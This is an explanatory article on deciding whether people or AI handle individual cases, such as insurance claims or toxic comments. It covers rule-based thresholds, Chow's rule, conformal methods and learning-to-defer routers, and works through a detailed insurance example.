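# Human-set allocation rules versus AI routing of individual cases

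## Three ways to decide who handles a case

Insurers divide claims between people and AI, and online platforms do the same with comments. Each claim or comment is a case. The allocation is the choice, made before work on a case begins, of whether a person or an AI will handle it. The person or system that makes this choice is the allocator. There are three basic designs: people set rules in advance and software applies them, an AI proposes an allocation for a person to approve, or an AI routes every case itself.

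In an invented example, a home insurer's customer reports that a burst pipe has ruined the kitchen floor, uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice, and asks for $3,800. The insurer has an AI system that can settle the claim alone, and it also employs adjusters to assess claims.

Suppose first that the insurer works by fixed rules. Months earlier, its claims managers wrote a rule that the AI settles water-damage claims under $5,000, unless someone was hurt or the AI is less than 90% sure of its answer. Software checks the burst-pipe claim against those conditions and leaves it with the AI because it meets them all. Nobody looked at this claim to decide who should take it. Anyone who had read the rule and knew how sure the AI was could have predicted that the AI would handle it.

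If the AI only proposes who should handle a claim, the claim waits until a supervisor reviews the proposal. For example, the AI might suggest settling a claim itself because the leak is routine and the invoice matches the photographs. The supervisor may accept, or she may remember a similar claim from the same address in the spring and give the file to an adjuster.

With AI routing, a model trained on several years of past claims estimates how well the AI and the adjusters would each handle this claim. It sends the claim to an adjuster, perhaps because something in the invoice resembles past invoices that led to disputes. No written rule or supervisor determines the choice, and the adjuster knows only that a claim has arrived.

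Insurers often divide the work within a claim rather than allocating whole claims. In *Claims AI's safest first win*, Green (2026) recommended using AI to assemble the facts and leaving the decision to human judgment, and Davis (2026) reported the same preference in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*. In *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter on moving work between people and machines, Inagaki (2003) called the two arrangements sharing and trading. In sharing, a person and a computer work on one function at the same time, while in trading, responsibility passes back and forth between them. Allocating whole cases is a kind of trading, so it always requires settling who makes the switch. An insurer that keeps every decision with its adjusters has settled this with a simple rule.

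### Four powers over the allocation

Allocation determines who decides whether to pay for the floor. The allocation can be wrong even if the payment decision is right, and vice versa. An adjuster can make a mistake on a claim that rightly went to a person, and the AI can happen to be right about a claim it should never have been given. An insurer that counts only wrong payments will not know whether to fix how it allocates claims or how it decides them.

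Allocation can be divided further into four powers: writing the rule, applying it to a case, approving the result, and changing the rule. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue for this kind of separation in research teams that include AI. Their framework assigns authority for individual actions, such as proposing, approving or reassigning, and someone must also hold the authority to change an authorization rule. The table applies this idea to the three designs. The rule owner is the person or body with authority to change the allocation rule or switch off the routing AI. The approver accepts or rejects a proposal before it takes effect.

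| Power | People fix rules | AI proposes | AI routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Rule owner | Rule owner sets the aims; the AI works out each proposal | Rule owner sets the aims and chooses the training data; training produces the rule |
| Applying it to a case | Software | The AI | The AI |
| Approving the result | Nobody, case by case | Approver | Nobody, case by case |
| Changing the rule | Rule owner, by editing the text | Rule owner, by changing the AI's instructions | Rule owner, by retraining the AI or switching it off |

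The bottom row has the same name in every column, which makes the designs on the right look better than they are. The managers can raise a dollar limit in minutes and list beforehand which claims will move. Retraining a model takes data and time, and they can find out which claims will move only by running the new model on old cases. If the routing AI keeps learning from its own results, the rule changes without anyone deciding to change it.

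The approval row also needs a caution, because Zheng and colleagues distinguish formal authority from effective influence. They argue that whoever controls which options reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without any right to approve it. They add that approval has substance only if the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and overrule in practice. A supervisor with four seconds per claim has formal authority but too little time to do these things.

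Real systems mix the designs. Our insurer might set a rule that a person handles every claim with an injury, let an AI route the rest, and have a supervisor approve the allocation of very large claims. Military engineers built a mixture decades ago in Aegis, the combat system on American warships. A small set of rules determines how Aegis operates, and Inagaki describes its modes. In one, the operator controls everything. In another, the weapon-delivery process runs automatically, but a person has to press the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, the system defends the ship without human action, because a person might not react in time. It is therefore more useful to ask who holds each power over a given class of cases than which design an organization has.

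### Scores, thresholds and review capacity

All three designs can use confidence scores. Many AI systems attach this score to each answer, and it is meant to be the probability that the answer is right. The rule in the example used a confidence score when it required the AI to be 90% sure.

A score is useful to a rule writer only to the extent that it matches how often the AI is right. This match is called calibration. A well-calibrated AI is right on about nine in ten of the claims it scores at 0.90. An AI that is right on only seven in ten claims at that score is overconfident, and the insurer takes on three times the errors it planned for. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI and people, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong, and that correcting this usually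 takes specialized technical work.

The threshold is the score below which the AI hands a case to a person. Each handover is a deferral, and the person who receives it is a reviewer. A higher threshold means more deferrals, but reviewers can handle only so many cases in a given time, which is their review capacity. Beyond that, either the queue grows or the reviewers start to skim. Tomašev and colleagues connect this limit to an old management idea, span of control, which is the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. They ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They give no general number, and there probably isn't one, because span of control varies with the goal and the field.

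A router is a model that decides whether the AI or an adjuster handles each claim. It may use the AI's confidence score, but unlike a plain threshold, it can also consider how well an adjuster would do. A low score suggests that the AI may be wrong, but an adjuster may be wrong too, because some claims are hard for everybody. A router can estimate how likely each is to be right, provided that someone has kept records of how the adjusters did.

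### From the Fitts list to adaptive automation

The question is much older than AI. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, worked with nine other psychologists on what people and machines should each do in future air traffic control. They credited people with detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, inductive reasoning and judgment. They credited machines with speed and smooth force, repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Read literally, their list is a rule for allocating each function to whichever does it better. But the psychologists warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and machines can now perceive patterns too. Critics have called the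 list outdated and static, but de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it as a theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. A less famous conclusion of the 1951 report matters more for anyone who plans to make a person the approver. It found that people are poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive when little happens. Fitts and colleagues therefore suggested that machines should monitor people.

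Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* and developed a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. In the simplified version that Inagaki reprints, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 it acts first and informs people afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores them. Later researchers asked instead who shifts tasks between the person and the machine. Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, call a system adaptable if the user can change its settings and adaptive if it changes itself based on assumptions about what the user needs. In automation, the operator shifts the tasks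 in an adaptable system and the machine shifts them in an adaptive one. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, which is adaptable because the pilot can adjust the level of automation at any time. Oppermann and colleagues also describe systems between the two types, which suggest changes for the user to choose from, much as the AI in the proposal design does.

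Neither scheme quite fits the insurer. If one scores the allocation itself on the ten levels, the proposal design sits at level 5 and the router at 7 or higher. But the software that applies the managers' fixed rule also sits at 7 or higher, since it acts without asking anyone first, even though people wrote the rule. The scale measures how far a machine acts without asking, but not who set the terms. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, later treated level of automation and allocation authority as separate concepts. The word "adaptive" doesn't show who set the terms either. Inagaki writes the triggers of adaptive automation as if-then rules, such as passing a function to the machine when a particular critical event occurs. By that standard, fixed claims rules and a trained router are both adaptive,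 and the term doesn't distinguish them by whether anyone can read and edit the condition, which is the difference that matters to a rule owner.

The older literature is more useful on whether the machine should make the switch at all. Inagaki takes the argument in favor from William Rouse, who began work on adaptive aids for pilots in the 1970s. The argument is that people who badly need help have little attention left to ask for it. The insurer's supervisor, for example, has the most allocations to approve and the least time for each on the morning after a storm. The argument against is that computers fail too, so someone has to watch the allocator on top of their own work. Aviation also has a principle that the human operator must keep final authority. Inagaki doubted that arguments alone could settle the question, and the laboratory experiments he reviewed had mixed results.

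### The same question for AI agents, and five tests

For decades, deciding who handles a case was mostly a problem for people who designed cockpits and control rooms. In 2026 it is a common one because of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as email or a database. Each action an agent is about to take is a case, and either the agent goes ahead or a person checks first. Someone who lets an agent draft emails freely but wants to see each one before it is sent has written an allocation rule. Tomašev and colleagues use almost the same pair of examples to argue that irreversible actions need stricter control than reversible ones. They also expect agents to hand tasks to other agents and to people, as well as receive them, and they criticize existing methods for dividing such work because they rely on simple heuristics that cope badly with change. Some research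 systems already mix the designs. In AutoResearchClaw, described by Zheng and colleagues, AI agents may move a research project from stage to stage on their own, but at certain checkpoints a human researcher controls whether it proceeds.

Anyone choosing or judging an arrangement can apply five tests. Accuracy is the share of all cases that end in the right decision, whether the AI or a person made it. The AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps is a poor substitute, because an allocator can raise that figure by overloading the reviewers with all the difficult cases. Speed is the time from a case's arrival to its decision, including the hours a claim waits in an approver's queue.

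A decision is auditable if someone who was not there can later establish from the records why a case went where it did. Auditing the burst pipe case under fixed rules requires the text of the rule as it stood that day and the values that the software checked. Auditing the router's decision requires considerably more information.

Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes a previously correct allocation wrong. It can come from a new kind of invoice fraud, an update to the AI, or a team of adjusters becoming hasty. An arrangement's resistance to drift depends on how much drift it can absorb and how soon someone notices the rest.

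Ease of revision is how much time, money and effort the rule owner needs to move a class of cases from the AI back to people, or the other way. Moving cases back to people requires staff who can still handle them, as well as a change to the rule's wording. Fitts and colleagues pointed out in 1951 that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand. Similarly, a claims manager can lower the AI's dollar limit in a minute but may then find that nobody on the staff has assessed a small water-damage claim for two years.

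## Writing the rule and setting its threshold

Under fixed rules, the claims managers make all their allocation decisions in advance. They list the kinds of claim they receive, estimate what mistakes and reviews cost, check the AI's confidence scores, compute a threshold, name the exceptions and test the draft rule on past claims. The arithmetic fits in a small spreadsheet, and most of the difficulty is in getting the inputs right.

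### Kinds of case and their prices

The list can only use facts that software can read when a claim arrives, such as the type of damage, the amount and whether anyone was hurt. "Complicated claims" is not a usable kind until someone says how to recognize one. Two kinds need separate lines if mistakes are more serious in one, or if the AI or the adjusters do noticeably worse on one. Otherwise, separating them only makes the rule harder to check.

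Suppose our insurer receives 1,000 small water-damage claims a day. A wrong decision costs it $200 on average, whether it overpays or has to reopen a refused claim after a complaint. An adjuster's review costs $10. Adjusters are right on 95% of the claims they review, so their mistakes add an average of $10 per claim, bringing the total cost of a reviewed claim to $20. The $200 is the least certain of these numbers, because customers complain about refusals but tend not to report overpayments.

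### Checking the scores

Next, the managers need past claims for which somebody has established the right decision. They sort these into bands by confidence score and compare the scores in each band with the share of claims the AI got right. In our example, the two match. Out of a day's 1,000 claims, the AI is right on 98% of the 700 it scores at about 0.98, 85% of the 200 it scores at about 0.85, and 60% of the 100 it scores at about 0.60. A real check needs plenty of claims near the likely threshold. With only 100 past claims in a band, an AI that is right 90% of the time in general can easily get anywhere from 84% to 96% of them right.

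Scores can fail this check badly and still be useful. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, looked at decision models, which are cheap models that return a probability for a yes-or-no question. By default, the vendors' software turns any score of 0.50 or more into a yes. Husain and Saha imagine a model that scores every faulty case at 0.40 and every sound one at 0.10. The default threshold catches none of the faults, while a threshold of 0.30 catches all of them with no false alarms. They recommend searching for the threshold on cases people have already labeled. The insurer could do the same by trying many thresholds on past claims and keeping the one that costs least. This only requires that higher scores go with more right answers, whereas computing a threshold from prices requires calibrated scores.

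Even that weaker requirement can fail. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising the threshold never lowers the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps if and only if the scores contain no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a band of scores in which the AI is right more often than on all the higher-scoring cases taken together. Doku looked for these reversals in data on movie ratings, online shopping and hospital triage. When the uncertainty came from missing data, such as a new user with few ratings, accuracy rose almost steadily with the threshold. When tastes had changed over time, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings produced as many reversals as setting cases aside at random, because those users had many ratings but the ratings were old. Doku recommends checking for inversion zones on held-out cases, which the developers did not use to build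 the system, before relying on any threshold.

### Chow's rule and the claims example

The formula for the threshold goes back to Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states Chow's rule this way: the system should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting the case. For the insurer, rejecting a case means sending it to an adjuster.

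Let p be the probability that the AI is right about a claim, r the reviewers' accuracy, E the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review.

- If the AI settles the claim, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E.
- If an adjuster reviews it, the expected cost is c + (1 − r) × E.

The claim should go to the adjuster when the AI's expected cost is higher than the adjuster's. Rearranging that condition gives p < r − c/E, so the threshold is r − c/E. With the insurer's numbers, it is 0.95 − 10/200, or 0.90.

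| AI's accuracy | Claims a day | Cost per claim if the AI settles it | Cost per claim if an adjuster reviews it | Who should handle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | $4 | $20 | AI |
| 85% | 200 | $30 | $20 | Adjuster |
| 60% | 100 | $80 | $20 | Adjuster |

Under the rule, the AI settles 700 claims and makes 14 mistakes, which cost $2,800. Adjusters review the other 300 for $6,000, so the expected daily cost is $8,800. That cost would be $16,800 if the AI settled every claim and $20,000 if adjusters reviewed every claim. The rule also produces the fewest wrong decisions, with 29 a day compared with 84 for the AI alone and 50 for adjusters alone.

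If the calculation leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes, r is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.95. A claim with a score of 0.93 would then go to an adjuster at a true cost of $20, when the AI could have settled it at an expected cost of $14. Our insurer happens to have no claims between 0.90 and 0.95, so its bill would stay at $8,800 a day, but managers who assumed perfect reviewers would budget only $5,800.

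The formula never puts the threshold above the reviewers' own accuracy, however expensive a mistake is. At $2,000 per mistake the threshold is 0.945, and at $2 million it is still just under 0.95. An adjuster who is right 95% of the time will not improve on an AI that is right 98% of the time by redoing its work, but might by checking its answer. The 95% is an average, since adjusters do better on some claims than on others.

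Nobody knows the cost of a mistake exactly, so the threshold is worth recomputing with other prices. At $400 per mistake it is 0.925, and the allocation doesn't change. At $100 it is 0.85, and the middle group of 200 claims costs the same whoever handles it. The managers therefore need only be fairly confident that a mistake costs more than $100, and don't have to defend the exact figure of $200.

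### Limited reviewers and two thresholds

The rule calls for 300 reviews a day. If the adjusters can manage only 200, they should review the 100 weakest claims first, because each of those reviews saves $60, while a review in the middle group saves $10. The AI then keeps 100 of the middle group, and the daily cost rises to $9,800. Each missing review costs the insurer $10 more than the review would have cost, and the insurer can use this figure when deciding whether to hire another adjuster.

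In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) score each case by the probability that the right answer is yes, so they need two thresholds. The software classifies cases below the lower threshold as no and those above the upper one as yes, and people review the rest. Given a review budget, the software searches for the pair of thresholds that produces the best results. If every mistake counts the same, the cases most worth reviewing are those nearest 0.5, where the software's accuracy is closest to chance. In simulations of 10,000 cases each, Muric and Minton found regions where further review brought almost no benefit. They assumed calibrated scores and perfect reviewers, so their results probably overstate the benefit of human review.

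Two thresholds also help when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose wrongly paying a claim costs $200, wrongly refusing one costs $1,000, and a review costs $10 and is always right. The AI should then pay claims that are at least 95% likely to be valid, refuse those that are at most 1% likely to be valid, and leave the rest to adjusters. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) gives another reason to use separate thresholds. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and when they contain estimation errors, a separate threshold for each class of answer gives a better balance of errors and deferrals. For example, an AI might be well calibrated when it recommends payment but very overconfident when it recommends refusal.

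### Named exceptions and a trial run

Our insurer's rule sends every injury claim to a person, whatever the AI's score. The cost of a mistake can't justify this exception, because the threshold has a ceiling. Even if a wrong decision on an injury claim cost $20,000, the formula would give a threshold just under 0.95, and the AI would keep an injury claim that it scored at 0.98. The exception needs a different justification. The insurer may have too few past injury claims to check the AI's scores on such claims. Senior adjusters may handle injury claims and be right 99% of the time, which would raise the threshold to nearly 0.99. Or the insurer may want a named person to answer for these decisions, which is not a factor in the formula.

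Exceptions that people can name in advance, such as injuries, should hold up better on new data than exceptions picked by a model trained on cases that the AI got badly wrong. Doku tested such a model on movie ratings, measuring the chance that it ranked a true exception above an ordinary case, where 0.5 is guessing. The model scored about 0.71 on the data it learned from and 0.61 to 0.62 on three sets of data that differed from it. What counted as an exception had changed with the data, which would not happen with a fixed category such as injuries.

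The last step is to test the whole draft on past claims that were not used to set the threshold. Husain and Saha suggest five-fold cross-validation, in which the software chooses a threshold on four fifths of the cases, measures the results on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. They also set minimum results beforehand and instruct the software to report a failure instead of relaxing them. The insurer's trial should show, for each kind of claim, how many go to adjusters and how many mistakes remain, because a good average can hide a kind of claim on which the AI does badly.

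If the AI already settles some claims and nobody checks them, the old records show what it decided but not whether it was right. Adjusters have to review a random sample of those claims before the managers can use them to set the threshold. The managers should also note which version of the AI produced the scores, since an update can make the threshold unsuitable.

### Setting a tolerated error rate instead

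Managers who can't agree on how serious a mistake is may still agree on how often they will tolerate one. They can then set only that rate and let software find the threshold from labeled cases, using conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques that attach guarantees to predictions. One of them, conformal risk control, keeps the expected rate of a chosen kind of error below a limit, provided that tightening the threshold never increases that error.

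The insurer's managers might allow the AI to make mistakes on up to 2% of all claims. They collect 999 past claims whose right answers are known. The software starts with a threshold so high that the AI keeps no claims, then lowers it step by step while counting the labeled claims that the AI would have kept and got wrong. It adds one to that count, as if the next new claim were certain to be a mistake, and divides by 1,000. It can continue lowering the threshold while the result is no more than 2%, which allows 19 mistakes. With 99 labeled claims, it could allow only one mistake, and with fewer than 49, the AI would keep no claims.

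If the 999 claims resemble the insurer's usual ones, the 700 or so with the highest scores contain about 14 mistakes. The software can therefore lower the threshold into the middle group until it has added five more mistakes, so the AI keeps roughly 30 claims that the price-based rule would have sent to adjusters. Each of those claims costs the insurer $30 instead of $20. Nobody derived the tolerated rate of 2% from the cost of mistakes and reviews, although it sounds strict.

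The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated; poor scores only mean that more claims go to people. It assumes that new claims come from the same mix as the labeled ones, in no particular order. A severe winter or a new fraud scheme would break that assumption. The guarantee holds on average, over new claims and over the labeled samples that the managers might have drawn, so the error rate can be far above 2% for one kind of claim if it is lower for the others. In this version, it also covers only the AI's mistakes, not the adjusters'.

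Statisticians have adapted conformal methods to data that change over time. Doku argues that resetting the threshold will not be enough when the score measures the wrong thing, as the number of old ratings did for users whose tastes had changed.

### Rules on the kind of case

A threshold relies on a number that the AI produces about itself. Managers can instead let the AI act only on the kinds of case where it has proved reliable. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai et al., 2022) tested this on comment moderation. Reddit's volunteer moderators can already set the AutoModerator program to report every comment that contains a certain word. Lai and colleagues proposed that moderators choose words to mark in advance where they trust an AI model. The software then reports a comment only if it contains a chosen word and the model predicts that it is toxic.

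The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write such rules. Half worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the model's training data, and half with comments from Reddit, which the model had not been trained on. Each person could search more than 20,000 comments and had to submit at least ten keywords. They were paid a bonus for the toxic comments their keywords caught, which was reduced for any harmless ones caught.

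Lai and colleagues compared four conditions on each site. One group saw the model's prediction next to each comment. A second group also saw highlights on the words behind each prediction, and a third got the highlights plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. The fourth group saw nothing from the model and wrote ordinary manual rules, which report every comment containing a given keyword. The table gives the precision of each condition, the share of reported comments that were toxic, with each person's keywords counted together as one set.

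| Arrangement | Wikipedia (familiar) | Reddit (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Keywords and model, predictions shown | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Keywords and model, predictions and highlights shown | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Keywords and model, predictions, highlights and word list shown | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Manual keywords, no model | 0.79 | 0.69 |

After about ten minutes of work, people with no moderation experience improved on the model's precision on both sites. On Wikipedia, their keywords combined with the model beat manual keywords by about 15 points. On Reddit, the combination did not beat manual keywords, and participants who had the word list did significantly worse than those who wrote manual rules. The list seems to have led them to choose common swearwords, which Reddit users often use harmlessly.

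One of the most productive keywords on Wikipedia was "you". As a manual rule it would be impractical, since it would report a large share of all comments. It worked well combined with the model, which was good at telling whether "you" was part of an attack. A rule writer who thinks only about which cases are bad will miss rules like this one, so it is better to ask where the model is accurate.

On the Reddit data, raising the model's threshold to 0.93 lifted its precision to only 0.58, while the keyword sets reached between 0.59 and 0.68. The comparison is rough because the keywords and the threshold catch different numbers of comments, but it suggests that knowing what kind of case it is can help where the model's scores are no longer informative.

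Precision doesn't account for toxic comments that no keyword covers, and ten keywords will certainly miss some, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy over all cases. Familiarity to the model is also not the only difference between Wikipedia and Reddit. On Reddit, a couple of insults happened to be excellent manual rules on their own. The model was weak by the standards of 2026, and a stronger one might perform better on unfamiliar comments. Moderators who had tried an earlier version on a Reddit forum asked the researchers to shut it down because of its false alarms.

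### Rules for whole types of task

An organization can also allocate tasks by type rather than case by case. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, provides a matrix for doing so. The team rates each type of task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has done on it so far. The last rating can be unproven, emerging, established, or mature.

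The ratings lead to one of four tiers or to a ban on AI. In tier 1 a person does the work with some help from the AI. In tier 2 the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. In tier 3 people check only a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if the team has no earlier data. In tier 4 the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit the work periodically.

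| Type of task | Low harm from errors | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to verify, AI mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to verify, AI established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, moderately easy to verify, AI established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Moderately defined, moderately easy to verify, AI established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
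| Moderately defined, moderately easy to verify, AI emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| AI unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

A new type of task always starts as unproven, however capable the AI is at other tasks. Promotion requires few errors and no critical ones over at least three work cycles to move from tier 1 to tier 2, five to tier 3 and eight to tier 4. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, which any team member can trigger without approval. Bara made promotion slow and demotion fast to counteract the habit of handing over too much too soon.

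The matrix accounts for verification, which the threshold formula leaves out. The insurer's $10 review depends on an adjuster being able to tell a right decision from a wrong one, and for some tasks nobody can do that cheaply. But the matrix has not been field-tested, and Bara describes the cycle counts and sampling rates as estimates that still need calibration. It also has no row for a well-defined, easily verified task on which the AI is still emerging. In Bara's own example, a software team assigns tier 1 to a script that alters live customer data, a task with high harm and an emerging AI, although every row that could apply bans AI. Bara calls the tiers defaults, so the team may depart from them, but then it is allocating the task by its own judgment and should write down its reasons.

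### What coarse categories lose

In the claims example, a coarse category would cost the insurer $8,000 a day. Without confidence scores, the managers would know only that all 1,000 claims were small water-damage claims, so they would have to send them all the same way. The AI is cheaper on average than the adjusters, so it would get every claim, and the insurer would pay $16,800 a day instead of $8,800. Adding a second category based on, say, the customer's surname wouldn't reduce that bill, because the category has to separate claims that the AI handles well from claims that it doesn't.

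If the categories have to stay coarse, designers can adapt the AI to them. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) studied a person who hands some decisions to an AI without reviewing its answers. The person and the AI see different features of each case. Cases that look identical to the person form a category, and the person must hand over all of a category or none of it.

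In the worked example, the person can distinguish four categories and the AI four signals, which makes 16 equally likely combinations. Each combination has a correct answer, such as 0, 8 or 40, and the loss is the squared distance between the decision and that answer. In one category the answer is always 40, so the person needs no help there. In the other three, the answer depends on signals that only the AI can see. The person's best guess in each is 12, with an average loss of 272.

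If a designer optimizes the AI for all 16 combinations, it answers with the average for each signal. The person sensibly uses it in the three difficult categories and ignores it in the easy one. But the easy category's 40s have raised all the AI's answers, and the average loss for person and AI together is 54.5. If the designer leaves out the easy category, the AI's answers fit the cases the person uses it for, and the loss drops to about 5.3. Tested alone on all 16 combinations, this second AI has a higher average loss than the first, about 268 against 202, so an insurer that picks its AI by overall accuracy could easily buy the wrong one.

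Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the two designs can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that finding the best design is computationally hard in general, although efficient methods exist when the person or the AI sees only a few features. A developer can instead watch where people use the AI, optimize it for those categories and repeat until further rounds bring no improvement. The resulting design may not be the best one, but it often did well in their simulations. Their model assumes the person knows whether they or the AI does better in each category, which a new user of an AI system won't know yet.

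Tailoring also makes the allocation harder to change. In the example, the tailored AI would have an average loss of about 1,049 in the category it never handles, compared with 590 for the general AI. If the adjusters who handled such a category left, the managers could assign it to the AI by editing one line of the rule, but they would have to retrain the AI first.

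## Letting the AI route each case

The threshold formula used the adjusters' average accuracy, 95%, for every claim, but a router can estimate their accuracy claim by claim. The main technique for building such a router is learning to defer, in which software learns from past cases when to hand a case to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed it in 2018 because systems that deferred on low confidence alone did not account for how well the person would do, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024).

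### The loss and the best rule

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly an allocation turned out. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version in which each case has a loss of 1 if whoever answers it, the AI or a person, is wrong, and 0 if the answer is right. The software looks for the router with the lowest average loss.

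Let p(x) be the probability that the AI is right about a case with features x, and h(x) the probability that the person is right about it. The best rule is for the AI to hand the case to the person when h(x) is greater than p(x). An AI with only a 60% chance of being right should still keep the case if the person has a 55% chance.

This version has no penalty for deferring, so the rule would hand over a case for the slightest gain in accuracy. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, use a loss with a fixed penalty for each deferral. The best rule then defers only when the person's expected loss is lower than the AI's by at least that penalty. If a review costs the insurer $10 and a mistake costs $200, the rule defers a claim only when the adjuster is at least 10/200, or five percentage points, more likely to be right than the AI. If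 reviewers are equally good at every claim, h(x) is constant and the rule reduces to Chow's rule, the earlier threshold formula.

### The claims example with uneven reviewers

Suppose the insurer's adjusters are right on 99.6% of the 700 easy claims, 99% of the 200 in the middle group and only 55% of the 100 hardest. The hardest might be claims where the leak was inside a wall and the photographs are misleading. The adjusters' average is still 95%, so the managers could not have seen this weakness in their spreadsheet.

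| Claims a day | AI right | Adjusters right | Cost per claim if the AI settles it | Cost per claim if an adjuster reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 easy | 98% | 99.6% | $4 | $10.80 |
| 200 middle | 85% | 99% | $30 | $12 |
| 100 hardest | 60% | 55% | $80 | $100 |

The threshold rule sends the middle and hardest groups to adjusters. The easy claims cost $2,800 a day, the middle group $2,400 and the hardest $10,000, for a total of $15,200 instead of the $8,800 the managers expected. A router that has learned both accuracy columns leaves the hardest 100 with the AI, where they cost $8,000, and the total falls to $13,200. Mistakes also fall slightly, from 61 a day to 56, and reviews fall from 300 to 200.

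A person who learns the same thing can save the same amount. If a claims manager breaks down the adjusters' results by the AI's confidence score, the 55% stands out, and she can add one exception to the rule: the AI keeps any claim it scores below 0.70. Adjusters then see only claims scored between 0.70 and 0.90, and the daily cost is $13,200, the same as with the router. The manager should write down the reason next to the exception, which looks like a mistake because it gives the AI the claims with the lowest confidence scores.

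She might also notice that neither the AI nor the adjusters handle these claims well. The AI's mistakes on them cost $80 a claim, so an inspection that always found the right answer would be worth up to that much. A router trained to choose between the AI and an adjuster can't add inspection as an option.

In this example, the saving comes from measuring the adjusters group by group, and it is the same whether a person or a model acts on the measurements. A router should do better than a person with a spreadsheet when there are many differences, or when they depend on combinations of facts that nobody would think to tabulate. With nine adjusters and 40 kinds of claim, the manager's table would have 360 cells, many with too few claims for her to draw a conclusion.

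### What data a router needs

A router learns from past cases where the facts, the right answer and a person's answer are all known. The insurer has all three only for claims that an adjuster decided and someone later checked.

The usual methods need far more training data to route cases among a whole team of reviewers. Developers typically train them on cases that every member of the team has answered. In the experiments in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025), the standard methods used 8,000 labeled images per expert on one dataset and 50,000 on another. If nine adjusters each reviewed the same 8,000 claims at $10 a review, the insurer would spend $720,000. A router that saves $2,000 a day over the threshold rule would take almost a year to earn that back.

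The manager's exception needs much less data. Sending the hardest claims to adjusters would be worthwhile only if they were right on at least 65% of them, five percentage points above the AI. If adjusters were right on 55% of 400 checked claims from that group, the margin of error would be about five points, which is small enough to rule out 65%. Adjusters see that many of the hardest claims in four days under the threshold rule, although finding out who was right may take months.

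Alves and colleagues reduced the data needed for a team of reviewers by training one model for all of them. The model uses the facts of a case and a reviewer's identity to estimate the probability that the reviewer would be right. Training it requires only one reviewer's answer per case, which is what most organizations have on file. Its estimates for reviewers with short records improve with what it learns about their colleagues.

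More data will not help if the reviewer has information that the router doesn't. Only a person with other facts, such as a doctor who has treated the patient for years, could outperform an AI that made the best possible use of the facts in a file. An adjuster may phone the customer and learn that the floor was already damaged. A router can learn from past claims that adjusters often do well on files like this one, but if two files look identical, it can't predict which one a phone call would settle. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where each party is better. That becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when the expertise depends on hidden information. They also point out that if delegation required a full understanding of every team member, the router could make the predictions itself and the team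 would be unnecessary.

### Training the AI and the router together or separately

In one-stage training, the AI and the router learn together. The loss ignores the AI's mistakes on cases that the router hands over, so the AI can specialize in the cases it keeps. In two-stage training, also called post-hoc, developers first train the AI on all cases, then train only the router.

Alves and colleagues argue that one-stage training is unsuitable for real workplaces because it produces an AI that is weakest on the cases it usually hands over, and the AI has to decide those cases itself if reviewers are away. Greenwood and colleagues' tailored AI had the same weakness in the category that its user kept. The objection seems serious for an insurer whose adjusters all get busy after the same storm.

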